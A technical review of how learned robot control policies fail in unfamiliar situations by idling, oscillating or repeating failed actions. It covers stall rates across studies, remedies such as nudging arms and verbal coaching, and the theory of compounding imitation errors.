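# Out-of-distribution failure in learned control policies: dithering, stalling and the limits of domain randomisation

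## Learned control policies, their training data and what dithering looks like

A learned control policy is a neural network that controls a machine such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. Engineers train the network on recorded examples or practice runs instead of writing rules for its behaviour, and it mostly works in situations that resemble its training. In other situations it can fail, sometimes by dithering, which means that the machine keeps operating but makes no progress. A robot arm may stop a few centimetres above a cup and stay there, swing back and forth between two cups, or repeatedly close its gripper on empty air, even though all its motors and cameras are working properly.

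### The control loop

Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and these measurements form an observation. The policy maps the observation to an action, such as a target angle for each joint of an arm. The motors carry out the action, which changes the state of the world. For example, the arm moves and may nudge a cup. The sensors then provide the next observation and the cycle repeats, typically tens of times a second.

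Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish this loop from training. During execution, a new observation can change the next action but not the network's parameters, so a policy that stalls does not learn how to recover.

Two kinds of training matter here. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions of a demonstrator, usually a person steering the robot by remote control. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. As Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, set it out, it cuts the demonstrations into pairs of an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that followed, and looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable:

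$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Nothing in the sum refers to the task. A moment when the demonstrator hesitated counts exactly as much as the moment of the grasp.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the policy learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained a small wheeled robot to drive to a target without a map. At each step the reward was $3(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the target, so the robot gained reward by approaching the target and lost a little with every step. It also received a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Turning on the spot for a hundred steps reduced the total reward by 0.1, a tenth of the collision penalty.

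Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so much of the training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would respond to each action. No simulator is exact. The term "reality gap" refers to both the difference between the simulator and the real machine and the resulting loss of performance.

Most current robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute part or all of it before taking in a new observation. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a two-armed robot to predict 50 actions at a time and executed 20 of them at 50 a second, so the arms moved for 0.4 seconds at a stretch without fresh input.

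Many policies are also memoryless, meaning they act only on the current observation. This is a handicap when the sensors show only part of the situation. For example, a photograph of a closed drawer does not show whether the spoon is already inside. In such cases the best action depends on what happened before, and *μVLA* (2026) points out that a memoryless policy cannot in general reproduce it. Action chunks do not solve this by themselves, because a policy can commit to half a second of motion and then choose the next chunk from the latest image alone.

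### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the policy's training data. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was rare or absent there. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) observes that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term, which is used for two different problems. Conditions can shift after training, as when a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images flies at night. A policy can also perform badly without any shift, in a situation that is part of its ordinary working conditions but appeared only rarely in the data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) adds that the dense and thin regions of the data can't be seen from outside, so a change that looks trivial to an engineer may take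 the policy out of the region where it is reliable.

OOD is therefore a matter of degree, as *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. It tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. It kept the tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and altered only the robot's hardware and set-up, in five steps of increasing severity. Pooled over eight models, success fell from 93.2% on the unaltered robot to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five steps.

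That smooth slope is partly an effect of averaging, and a particular policy's performance can drop sharply under a particular disturbance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LIBERO-MOR*, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Under motion blur, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, kept 60.5% of its normal success at the mild setting, 28.6% at the medium one and 2.2% at the strong one. Another, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three.

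The kind of change also matters. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies each change by whether it alters the images, the instruction or the behaviour that an expert would need to show. Its running example is an arm that has learned to put a carrot on a plate.

An unfamiliar appearance, such as a dimmer lamp or a new tablecloth, does not change the correct motion. Current models handle such changes fairly well. For one VLA model, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.9% success under changed lighting and 94.1% under changed backgrounds. Success is lower, at 65.7%, when the camera is moved, although this too changes only the image.

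**Unfamiliar position or speed.** The arm starts somewhere the demonstrations never started, or a gust leaves a drone moving faster than it ever did in training. In the *RoboSeed* figures, changed starting positions were the worst of these categories, at 60.8%, but the ranking is rough because some categories contain harder cases than others. The evidence on false position readings conflicts. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the policy receives and saw no loss (93.1% against 93.2%), while in the *LIBERO-MOR* tests similar noise was the second most damaging disturbance. The two studies share some models. Differences in the size of the noise, or in how each test harness feeds the reading to the model, might explain the conflicting results.

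When the dynamics change, the same command has a different effect, because the payload is heavier or a motor has worn. Cameras often can't detect this. Cui and colleagues call such faults latent, and their examples include commands that the arm executes 5 to 50% too strongly or too weakly. A model with extra training on varied images did better when the camera moved, but no better on these faults. Telling the model about the change may not help either. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested models with a cue, in words or in the image, that an object was heavier. Some did not adapt their lift at all, and two commanded a faster lift when given the visual cue, whereas people lift heavy things more slowly.

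**Changed task.** The instruction now asks for the carrot in the sink, or for a knife instead of a carrot. Changing only the wording can also reduce success. *LIBERO-MOR* mixed competing content into the instruction without changing the goal. Two of seven models fell to nearly zero even at the mildest setting, and the other five kept 60 to 73% of their success.

Domain randomisation is meant to widen the training distribution by varying the simulator's physics, sensors or appearance, usually from one episode to the next. To train a robotic hand to plug in a connector, for example, Chen and colleagues varied friction, mass and inertia, applied varying forces to loose objects, and changed the colours and textures of the scene.

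### Three forms of dithering

**Idling** means that the arm hovers in place. The connector study uses a simple test that adds up how far the joints moved between one step and the next, and flags the policy as idle when the total stays below a threshold for longer than a set time. The threshold has to suit the machine, and the same team needed different settings for different policies. On the real hand, they compared successive predicted actions instead of joint positions. For cars, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses a cruder rule, which counts a car as idle if it stays still for 8 seconds before the test times out.

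**Oscillation** is movement in which successive actions largely undo one another. *ROG-Grasp* (2026) describes an arm policy, trained on 50 demonstrations, that could swing between neighbouring vegetables in a cluttered scene without a stable grasp on any. A simple measure is net displacement divided by path length:

$$R = \frac{\lVert x_T - x_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert}$$

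Here $x_t$ is the position at step $t$. A straight run gives 1 and pure to-and-fro gives 0. The quantity has to suit the motion, however. One of the wheeled robots of Amir and colleagues turned right, then left, then right again, for ever. It never left its spot, so its path length was zero and the ratio was undefined. Measured on its heading angle the ratio works. (The policies in that study had all passed a bar of 96% success in training.)

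**Repetition** is making the same failed attempt over and over. In *VILAS* (2026), a gripper sometimes opened and closed at the target without completing a grasp. The movement can be large and look purposeful, so a test for repetition should count completed subgoals. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) declares a stall when no subgoal has changed status for 320 steps, which would be 16 seconds at 20 steps a second. This rule catches all three forms of dithering, but it needs a list of subgoals and a way to check them.

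A made-up example shows how the measures work together. Suppose an arm that receives 50 commands a second has to pick up a mug 300 millimetres away, and we watch four 10-second runs. For simplicity, we track the hand instead of the joints and call the arm idle if the hand moves less than 0.5 millimetres per step for 2 seconds. The idling hand trembles by 0.1 millimetres at each of 500 steps. The oscillating hand swings ten times, moving 30 millimetres out and 28 back each time. The repeating hand makes four attempts, each time going down 60 millimetres, closing on nothing and coming back up.

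| Run | Path length | Net displacement | Ratio | Longest near-still spell | Gripper closings | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reach | 330 mm | 300 mm | 0.91 | 0.5 s | 1 | 1 |
| Idling | 50 mm | 2 mm | 0.04 | 10 s | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillation | 580 mm | 20 mm | 0.03 | 0.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition | 480 mm | 0 mm | 0.00 | 0.4 s | 4 | 0 |

The ratio separates the good run from the bad ones, but not the bad ones from each other. The idling test has to come first, because otherwise a tremor of a tenth of a millimetre would be classed as oscillation. Gripper closings then separate the last two rows. The bad runs count as dithering only because the last column stays at zero, since an arm that is successfully wiping a table also has a ratio near 0.

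Most benchmarks record only whether the task succeeded, so the percentages in the previous part show how often policies fail in unfamiliar conditions but not how many of those failures were stalls. Success rates also don't show how well the robot moved in the successful attempts. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found cases where models had similar success rates under the same disturbance but differed widely in the smoothness and efficiency of their motion.

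"Hover-like dithering" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, so a search for it will find little. Papers on robot arms use the terms idling, stalling and repetition loops. Driving researchers use the term inertia problem, which goes back to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), where imitation-trained cars stopped too much and had difficulty restarting. In the related copycat problem, a policy that receives its own history learns to repeat its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats both as unsolved problems in imitation learning. Rapid switching of the motor commands is called chattering. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, by Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, calls it "control signal oscillation" and links it to poor control, high power use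 and wear. A drone can chatter and still reach its destination, so chattering is not always dithering. Howard's *The Irrational Machine* (2025) does use the verb "dithers", alongside flip-flop, perseveration loop and paralysis, but for route planners in a grid world, not for neural networks that drive robots.

### Failures that are not dithering

An unfamiliar situation can also make a policy lose control, so that a drone tumbles, a car leaves its lane or an arm sweeps a glass off the table. Some of the wheeled robots that Amir and colleagues examined would drive straight into an obstacle even when a direction beside them was free. Agia separates failures by urgency. Erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans contradict each other, need to be caught fast because they may lead to a collision. Failures of task progress, in which the robot stalls in place or drifts, are less urgent.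 Idling clearly belongs to the second group. Oscillation is harder to classify, because contradictory plans may be what keeps an arm swinging between two cups.

A policy can also fail without dithering, by moving smoothly to an object and grasping it well when it is not the one in the instruction. In real-robot trials, *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that a widely used policy often took the nearest or the wrong object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) separates grasping skill from object choice by counting the episodes in which the robot grasped anything at any point and the episodes that ended with the instructed object in the gripper. A large gap between the counts points to wrong choices, although it also includes episodes in which the robot dropped the right object. The idling test and the displacement ratio would not detect a wrong-object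 run, which is identifiable only by its missing subgoal.

### When standing still is safe

For a robot arm over a table, stopping is usually the least bad failure. The arm holds its pose, nothing falls, and someone can restart it. Agia's judgement that a stall needs no immediate intervention is about robots that handle objects, and it does not apply to every machine. A car that stops in live traffic becomes an obstacle, and drivers behind may hit it. Howard notes more generally that prolonged inaction can permit harm through delay. A drone uses charge just to stay in the air, so if it hovers with two minutes of battery left, it has less than two minutes to reach a place where it can land.

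## How often robot policies stall, and what resolves a stall

Stall rates come from a handful of studies that reviewed failed runs. In some of these studies, more than 80% of failures involved dithering. The figures are hard to compare because each study counted something different. Some of the stalls happened in situations very similar to the training data.

### Stalls among failed runs

The idling study by Chen and colleagues covers nine simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack. People controlled the arms remotely to record 214 to 616 demonstrations of each task. The team trained a network called PAC (Perceiver Actor-Critic) on these recordings and ran it 1,000 times per task, for up to 50 seconds each time. They flagged the arms as idle when, for eight timesteps, the joints moved by less than 0.06 in total between adjacent 20-step chunks.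 The arms idled in 84.9% of the failed runs.

The team also tried a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a sequence of actions. Only 22.3% of its failures contained idling. It could still get stuck retrying the same approach, which counts as repetition rather than idling, so the almost fourfold difference in idling doesn't establish an equal difference in dithering. Part of the gap may also come from the idling test, whose settings varied between policies.

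These percentages cover only failed runs, and a stall in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. For example, an arm that has knocked the fruit off the table may stop moving because there is nothing left to pick up. Chen and colleagues describe idling as a cause of failure, but their modest gains from breaking the stalls suggest that it was often a symptom.

The highest figures for repetition come from a low-cost arm called the SO-101. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on four tabletop tasks, such as packing snacks into a box, with 20 trials for each pairing. Of the 320 trials, 181 failed, and Yu and Qiu marked a "repetition loop" in 171 of the failures (94%). Their broad definition covers any repeated, oscillatory or redundant actions that make no meaningful progress. They write that they gave each failure a single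 label, but their counts add up to 489 labels for 181 failures. Unstable grasps also account for 171 labels, so many of the loops were probably the arm trying again after the object had slipped.

Trying again after a missed grasp is sensible unless the retries keep failing, as they usually did. Yu and Qiu counted 127 occasions on which a policy could have recovered from an error, and the policies recovered on 19 of them. The best policy, π0.5, recovered on 8 of 26 occasions, and the worst, SmolVLA, on 1 of 31.

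Stall rates can also differ enormously between policies that learned from the same recordings. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used another SO-101 to compare four policies on one task, picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling counted how often the arm never really started, meaning that no joint moved 60 degrees from its starting position within the 30-second limit. The main comparison gave these results:

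| Policy | Demonstrations | Arm never started |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | original | 0 of 300 episodes |
| π0.5 (two training methods) | original | 0 of 310 |
| SmolVLA | original | 94 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy | original | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy | opening pause removed | 15 of 150 |

A general stall rate for robot policies would therefore mean little. Even among SmolVLA models trained on 200 demonstrations and differing only in the random elements of their training, one froze in 8 of 10 episodes and another froze in none.

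### Pauses copied from demonstrations

The last row of the table suggests a cause. Each of Cowling's demonstrations opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. A policy that imitates such data can learn to stay at the starting pose. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, Diffusion Policy nearly always started, and its successes rose from 3 of 110 episodes to 49 of 150. A control model trained on the uncut recordings and tested alongside the new models still failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment does not explain the improvement. However, two other models trained on the uncut recordings with a slightly different procedure started in 12 of 20 episodes.

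Chunk length may explain why some policies copied the pause and others did not. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds of motion at a time. Most demonstrations contained no movement for at least that long at the start, so the policies were trained to stay still there. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds, long enough to include the start of the movement. But π0.5 predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, and Cowling does not explain why.

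Pauses also occur in the middle of a task. Operators slow down just before they grasp a glass or insert a peg, and the PAC policy tended to idle at the same points. Chen and colleagues considered whether the policy was repeatedly predicting the same ineffective action or jumping between very different actions that cancelled out. They found that the variance of its sampled actions was 0.00038 in idle states and 0.0023 elsewhere, about six times higher. This supports the first explanation, and a later section discusses why a network settles on one ineffective action. The result applies only to idling, because a policy that swings widely between two actions moves too much for the idling detector to flag it.

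To keep a policy from learning the pauses in its training data, Chen and colleagues removed actions below a small size. They also had the policy execute 40 steps instead of 20 before taking a new observation. Idling fell from 84.9% of failures to 3.5%, but the changes often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. This is probably because precise work also consists of small actions, so a filter that removes hesitation before a grasp also removes some of the fine alignment. The longer interval between observations, 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4, may also have lowered success, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

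Cowling's cut avoided this trade-off because it touched only the opening seconds, when the arm had nothing precise to do.

### A hand that had no pauses to copy

The connector experiment in the idling study is harder to explain because its training data came from simulation and contained no human hesitation. A robot arm with a three-fingered hand had to pick up a connector and fit it into a socket. Chen and colleagues first used RL to train an expert policy with access to the simulator's exact state. They then collected a million of the expert's runs and trained a second policy, an ACT network, to reproduce them from what the real robot can sense: five camera images, joint angles, wrist pose and fingertip touch.

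Besides randomising the physics, the team gave 700,000 of the runs random colours and textures, and the other 300,000 realistic images with random lighting. Chen and colleagues report that these data contained no pauses to filter out. On the real robot, the policy still idled in 90% of its failures.

This is the study's strongest evidence that a policy can stall even when its training data contains no stalls. A million varied simulated runs did not prevent it. Randomisation may still have reduced idling, but the team did not compare the policy with one trained without it. The 90% figure is also imprecise, because each success rate in this experiment comes from only 20 trials.

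Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The real robot's observations may have differed from those in the simulator, which would make this an OOD stall. Or the sensors may not have been able to distinguish neighbouring states, such as a connector that is almost seated and one that is slightly off. The second problem would also exist in simulation, where the student policy uses the same kind of cameras. Counting the same policy's idle spells in simulation would help to decide between the explanations, but the study gives only the real-world figure.

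### Pushing the arm out of a stall

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is simple. When the detector flags an idle spell, a short program overrides the policy and nudges the arms back towards the pose in which they started. It commands the joint positions

$$a = \sigma\, q_t + (1-\sigma)\, q_0$$

where $q_t$ is the current position, $q_0$ the starting position and $\sigma$ a number that sets the strength of the push. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the value used in simulation, the target lies 40% of the way back. A joint that has turned 50 degrees from its starting position gets a target of 30 degrees. The policy then resumes from wherever the arm has got to. On the real robot, the program instead raised the arm by 5 centimetres over half a second.

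The method needs no new training, and success rates rose in all three set-ups. For PAC, average success over the nine tasks rose by 4.4 percentage points. The gain was nearly 10 points for the fruit bowl but small for the insertion tasks, where objects often ended up far from any position in the demonstrations. The diffusion policy improved from 46.7% to 56.7% on one task and from 58.3% to 63.3% on another. These gains are only six and three extra successes in 60 trials each, and could be due to chance. On the real connectors, the share of complete insertions rose by 15 to 35 points, or three to seven extra successes in 20 trials.

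The push is towards the starting pose because all demonstrations pass through that region, so the policy is more likely to have good data there. Random noise did worse in the simulated tests, but the difference might come from timing rather than direction, because the noise could occur at any moment in a run and the push came only during a stall.

Chen and colleagues also trained on the stalls, fine-tuning the policy to make the actions that led to idling in failed runs less likely. This raised the average success rate by about 3 points compared with learning from the successful runs alone.

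Some stalls on real arms are partly mechanical. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "execution deadlock" in which successive commands barely differ. The motors then produce too little force to overcome static friction, or the command falls into a dead zone where the controller does not respond. Because the arm stays still, the cameras show the same scene and the policy repeats nearly the same command. Li and colleagues add random noise to the starting point from which their diffusion policy computes its next actions, but only when recent action sequences differ by less than a set amount. They report 59% shorter episodes on average. Real arms needed stronger noise than simulated ones, as one would expect if friction is part of the problem.

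But a push can restore movement without restoring progress. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studied a simulated agent that pushes a block to a goal position. The agent is a planner, not a policy in the strict sense. At every step it uses a learned model to predict the results of possible actions, searches for a short plan that should bring the block closer to the goal, executes the first part and plans again. In most failed episodes, the block stopped moving while the model kept predicting progress.

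The agent got stuck in a loop because the planner started each search from its previous plan. When the agent moved out and back without moving the block, the next search began from the same scene with nearly the same plan, and so produced nearly the same result. Lee and colleagues broke the loop by starting each search from a random plan. On a block shape from the training data, this raised success from 53.3% to 66.0%. Further training the model on the planner's own runs raised it to 76.0%. With both changes, the agent no longer idled in any of the remaining failures they examined, but in 76 to 92% of them the block still did not move. The model mispredicted the effects of the agent's actions, and starting from a random plan does not correct that error.

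### Naming the next step

Tao and colleagues tried to resolve stalls with verbal instructions instead of a push. Their system, CoachSI, is designed for long household tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then lighting the stove. They collected 500 stalled states from failed runs of two policies on 15 tasks. One policy was a VLA model, and the other was a "world action model", which predicts future camera images together with its actions. They restored the simulator to each stalled state and let the policy that had stalled there continue six times under each of several instructions.

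With the original task instruction, 97% of continuations made no further progress in 320 steps. When an instruction named the correct next step, such as turning on the front right burner, the policies completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often.

The absolute gain was only 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.6). Combined with the multiple, this implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so roughly 87% of the continuations with the right instruction still did not complete the next subgoal in the allotted time. The evidence supports Tao and colleagues' conclusion that a stalled policy has the skill and lacks only the next step, but only for a minority of stalls. They point out that the policies succeed at single skills in 79% and 86% of ordinary attempts, but those attempts begin from a fresh start. An arm halfway through a long task may be in a position from which the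 policy was never trained to perform the skill.

The policies responded to the instruction's meaning, not merely to a change of wording. In a test on 228 of the states, a paraphrase of the original instruction added only 1.3 points, which could be chance, and naming the wrong step lowered task success.

Tao and colleagues then replaced the perfect instructions, which relied on the simulator's internal state, with instructions from a vision-language model (VLM), a general-purpose network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Using only camera images, the VLM recovered 91% of the gain. But when it chose an instruction before every action chunk throughout an episode, the world action model's success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the VLM's instructions, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed on its own, and it failed even more of the ones it would otherwise have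 completed.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a helper that intervenes less. A VLM watches the robot and steps in only when it goes for the wrong object or moves for six seconds without verified progress, such as bringing its hand at least 2 centimetres closer to the target. The VLM first rewords the instruction. If the robot then misses twice, the VLM may briefly steer the arm itself. On 200 kitchen scenes, this raised the success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the VLA model from the CoachSI study, from 57.5% to 70.5%. Repeating the original instruction every eight seconds did not help, with a success rate of 56.5%.

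Shen and colleagues also give a formula for when a helper is worth having. Let $b$ be the policy's own success rate, $s$ the share of its failures that the helper rescues and $r$ the share of its successes that survive the helper's presence. Success with the helper is $br + (1-b)s$, which is at least $b$ when

$$r \ge 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,s$$

For Shen and colleagues' system, $b$ is 0.575 and $s$ is 0.435, so the helper had to preserve 68% of the policy's successes to break even, and it preserved 90%. Tao and colleagues' figures also give a threshold of 68%, but their overall success rate implies that their helper preserved only about 57%. Some of those losses are due to chance, because rerunning a policy changes some outcomes even without a helper. The main difference may be that Shen and colleagues' helper waited for a stall, while Tao and colleagues' issued instructions throughout. But the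 two teams also used different policies and VLMs, and Shen and colleagues gained only 5.5 points with a weaker VLM.

Even in the better system, recovering from a stall was harder than detecting it or explaining the task. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at a skill, 22 still did not reach their goal after the helper intervened.

CoachSI worked better as a source of training data. Tao and colleagues kept 694 successful coached runs, replaced the step-by-step instructions in the records with the original task instruction, and fine-tuned the world action model on them. The model then succeeded in 59.3% of episodes without a coach, compared with 51.9% after the same amount of training on its own successes and 49.4% after the same amount on extra human demonstrations. The fine-tuning did not change the part of the network that produces motor commands, so at least some of the earlier stalls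 came from the part that predicts what should happen next.

### Were the stalled states unfamiliar?

The studies of policies did not measure how far the stalled states were from the training data, so it is unclear whether all of these stalls were OOD failures. For the connector task, Chen and colleagues inferred from the move to a real robot that the distribution had shifted. In their simulated tasks, however, the idling often occurred at places that the demonstrations covered, where the operators had slowed down.

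Tao and colleagues selected their 500 states because the policy was not making progress, not because the states were unfamiliar. The correct instruction gave the largest relative improvement, 6.3 times, in states where the policy had not yet completed any subgoal. Many of those states must be fairly close to an ordinary starting position, though the kitchen could still have been unusual.

Yu and Qiu trained and tested their policies on the same SO-101 arm and introduced no deliberate shift. The arm's joints have play, and small errors can add up until it reaches a position absent from the demonstrations. This could plausibly produce an OOD state, but they did not track it. Cowling's frozen arms are closer to a counterexample, because they stopped at the starting pose, which appears in every demonstration. The one known shift was the lighting, which was about half as bright as in the recordings.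 In brighter light, Diffusion Policy models trained on the uncut recordings started moving in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2, so the dim light contributed to the freezing. SmolVLA improved only slightly, from 32 to 36 of 50.

Shen and colleagues recorded whether each task was in the training data. Without help, the policy completed 54.7% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on and 32.8% of those it had not, but not all of the failures were stalls.

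The most direct comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested the block-pushing planner on a T-shaped block from the training data and on two new shapes, a bar and a square. The planner failed more often with the new shapes, succeeding in 53.3% of episodes with the T, 26.0% with the bar and 23.3% with the square. For all three shapes, at least 97% of the failures were stalls. Stalls therefore rose from about 45% of all episodes with the T to more than 70% with the bar or the square.

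Lee and colleagues found a different effect when they coloured the block red or darkened the image strongly. The planner's internal representation lost much of its information about the block's angle. Success with the red block fell to 11.3%, but the agent kept moving in at least nine-tenths of those failures.

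## How a policy reaches states its training data does not cover

A policy can reach an unfamiliar state in two ways. Its own small errors can carry the machine there, or something outside the policy can change, such as the lighting, the load or the strength of a motor. Preventing stalls requires knowing which has happened, because most remedies for drift from the policy's own errors do little about outside changes.

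### How small errors compound

No trained policy copies its demonstrator perfectly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives three reasons: the network may be too small to reproduce the demonstrator's decisions, the recordings are finite, and the world is partly random, so the same action can have different results. Any of these can put a gripper a few millimetres off the demonstrated path. The next camera image then differs slightly from the recorded ones, the next action is a little less accurate, and the arm moves further from the path.

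The standard example is ALVINN, a self-driving system from the late 1980s. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) recounts that the human driver always kept to the centre of the road while recording training data. When the trained car drifted to the side, it had no examples of steering back.

A test on held-out demonstrations won't reveal this problem, because it measures accuracy only in states the demonstrator visited. Gao and colleagues warn that low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee success once the policy is in control.

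Some simple arithmetic shows when errors get out of hand. Let $e$ be the distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose the policy adds a fresh error of 0.01 at every step. What happens to the deviation that already exists depends on the machine and the policy together. If each step enlarges it by 20%, then

$$e_{t+1} = 1.2\,e_t + 0.01$$

Starting from zero, the deviation is 0.26 after 10 steps, 1.87 after 20 and about 12 after 30. If each step instead shrinks it by 20%, so that $e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + 0.01$, the deviation never exceeds 0.05, the point at which the 20% correction equals the 0.01 error added at each step.

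A more accurate policy helps little in the growing case, where halving the fresh error to 0.005 delays any given deviation by less than four steps. The shrinking case is not necessarily safe either, because a deviation of 0.05 is out-of-distribution if the demonstrations never strayed more than 0.02 from the path.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs at most 1. The chance of a first mistake at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After it, the policy may be in states it has no data for and could go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

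$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figure would be 0.1. This is a worst case, but problems exist in which the cost really does grow with the square of the task's length.

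Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed an early case of dithering while testing a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They trained a controller to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program, but the controller often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the data never showed how to get free from right beside an obstacle. More demonstrations from the same planner did not help.

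Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which begins with ordinary imitation. The learned policy then runs by itself, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. These examples join the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If Mario walks into an obstacle, the expert's label for that state enters the data, and the next policy can learn to get free.

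In a kart-racing game, a policy trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, while the policy trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds. In Mario, letting the expert take over part of the time in early rounds helped slightly. Ross and colleagues suspect that without this help, the data filled up with near-identical frames of a stuck Mario.

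The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with $u$, so the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that a single policy can achieve over all the states collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the mistake is irreparable, such as a broken glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

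DAgger is also awkward to use with human demonstrators. The half-trained policy has to run on the real robot, and the demonstrator has to say afterwards what the robot should have done, without feeling the effect of the correction. When Laskey and colleagues had ten people train a robot with both DAgger and plain behavioural cloning, behavioural cloning did better.

### Continuous actions make the worst case worse

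The quadratic bound treats any action that differs from the expert's as an error. This suits a game controller with four buttons, but a joint angle is continuous, so a policy will almost never output exactly the expert's value. This makes $\epsilon$ close to 1 and the bound useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how close the policy's actions are to the expert's, and shows that error can grow much faster than quadratically. The paper constructs a family of seemingly harmless control problems. The machine is stable, meaning that two runs under the same commands converge exponentially fast, and it stays stable under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its actions change gradually with the state. Yet for any method that produces smooth, deterministic, memoryless policies,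 the family contains a problem on which the error in operation is exponentially larger than the best achievable error on the demonstrations. The gap grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

The theorem assumes that the machine's dynamics are unknown and that the learner cannot interact with the machine or the expert after the demonstrations. It establishes that such problems exist but does not imply that a typical robot task is one of them.

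The proof uses two machines that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each settles down if left alone, but the expert for one would destabilise the other. In one version of the construction, a policy that has copied the demonstrated behaviour multiplies any sideways deviation by $1.5 + a$ per step on machine A and by $a - 0.875$ on machine B. The number $a$ is the policy's response to sideways deviations, about which the demonstrations contain no information. Choosing $a = -1.5$ removes the deviation on A but more than doubles it at every step on B. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, still enlarges it by 19% per step on both, or about 170-fold in 30 steps. (Machine A normally settles because its two directions of motion interact, and the copied behaviour cancels that interaction.)

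Sending no commands would keep both machines stable, but it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on such a system, random commands did better than every learned policy. During training, the policies' error when controlling the system rose while their error on held-out demonstrations fell.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. They are easiest to see in a one-dimensional version, where $x_{t+1} = \pm\rho x_t + u_t$. The size $\rho > 1$ is known but the sign is unknown, so the right correction $u_t$ is either $-\rho x_t$ or $+\rho x_t$.

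- A policy that uses time or memory can alternate between the two corrections, which brings $x$ to zero within two steps. It can also work out the sign from the effect of its last action.
- A policy can choose between them at random. Each step then has a 50% chance of ending the problem, and long runs of bad luck are rare. The randomness has to depend on the state, because adding the same noise everywhere does not help.
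- An abrupt policy can switch between the corrections in narrow bands of distance from zero.

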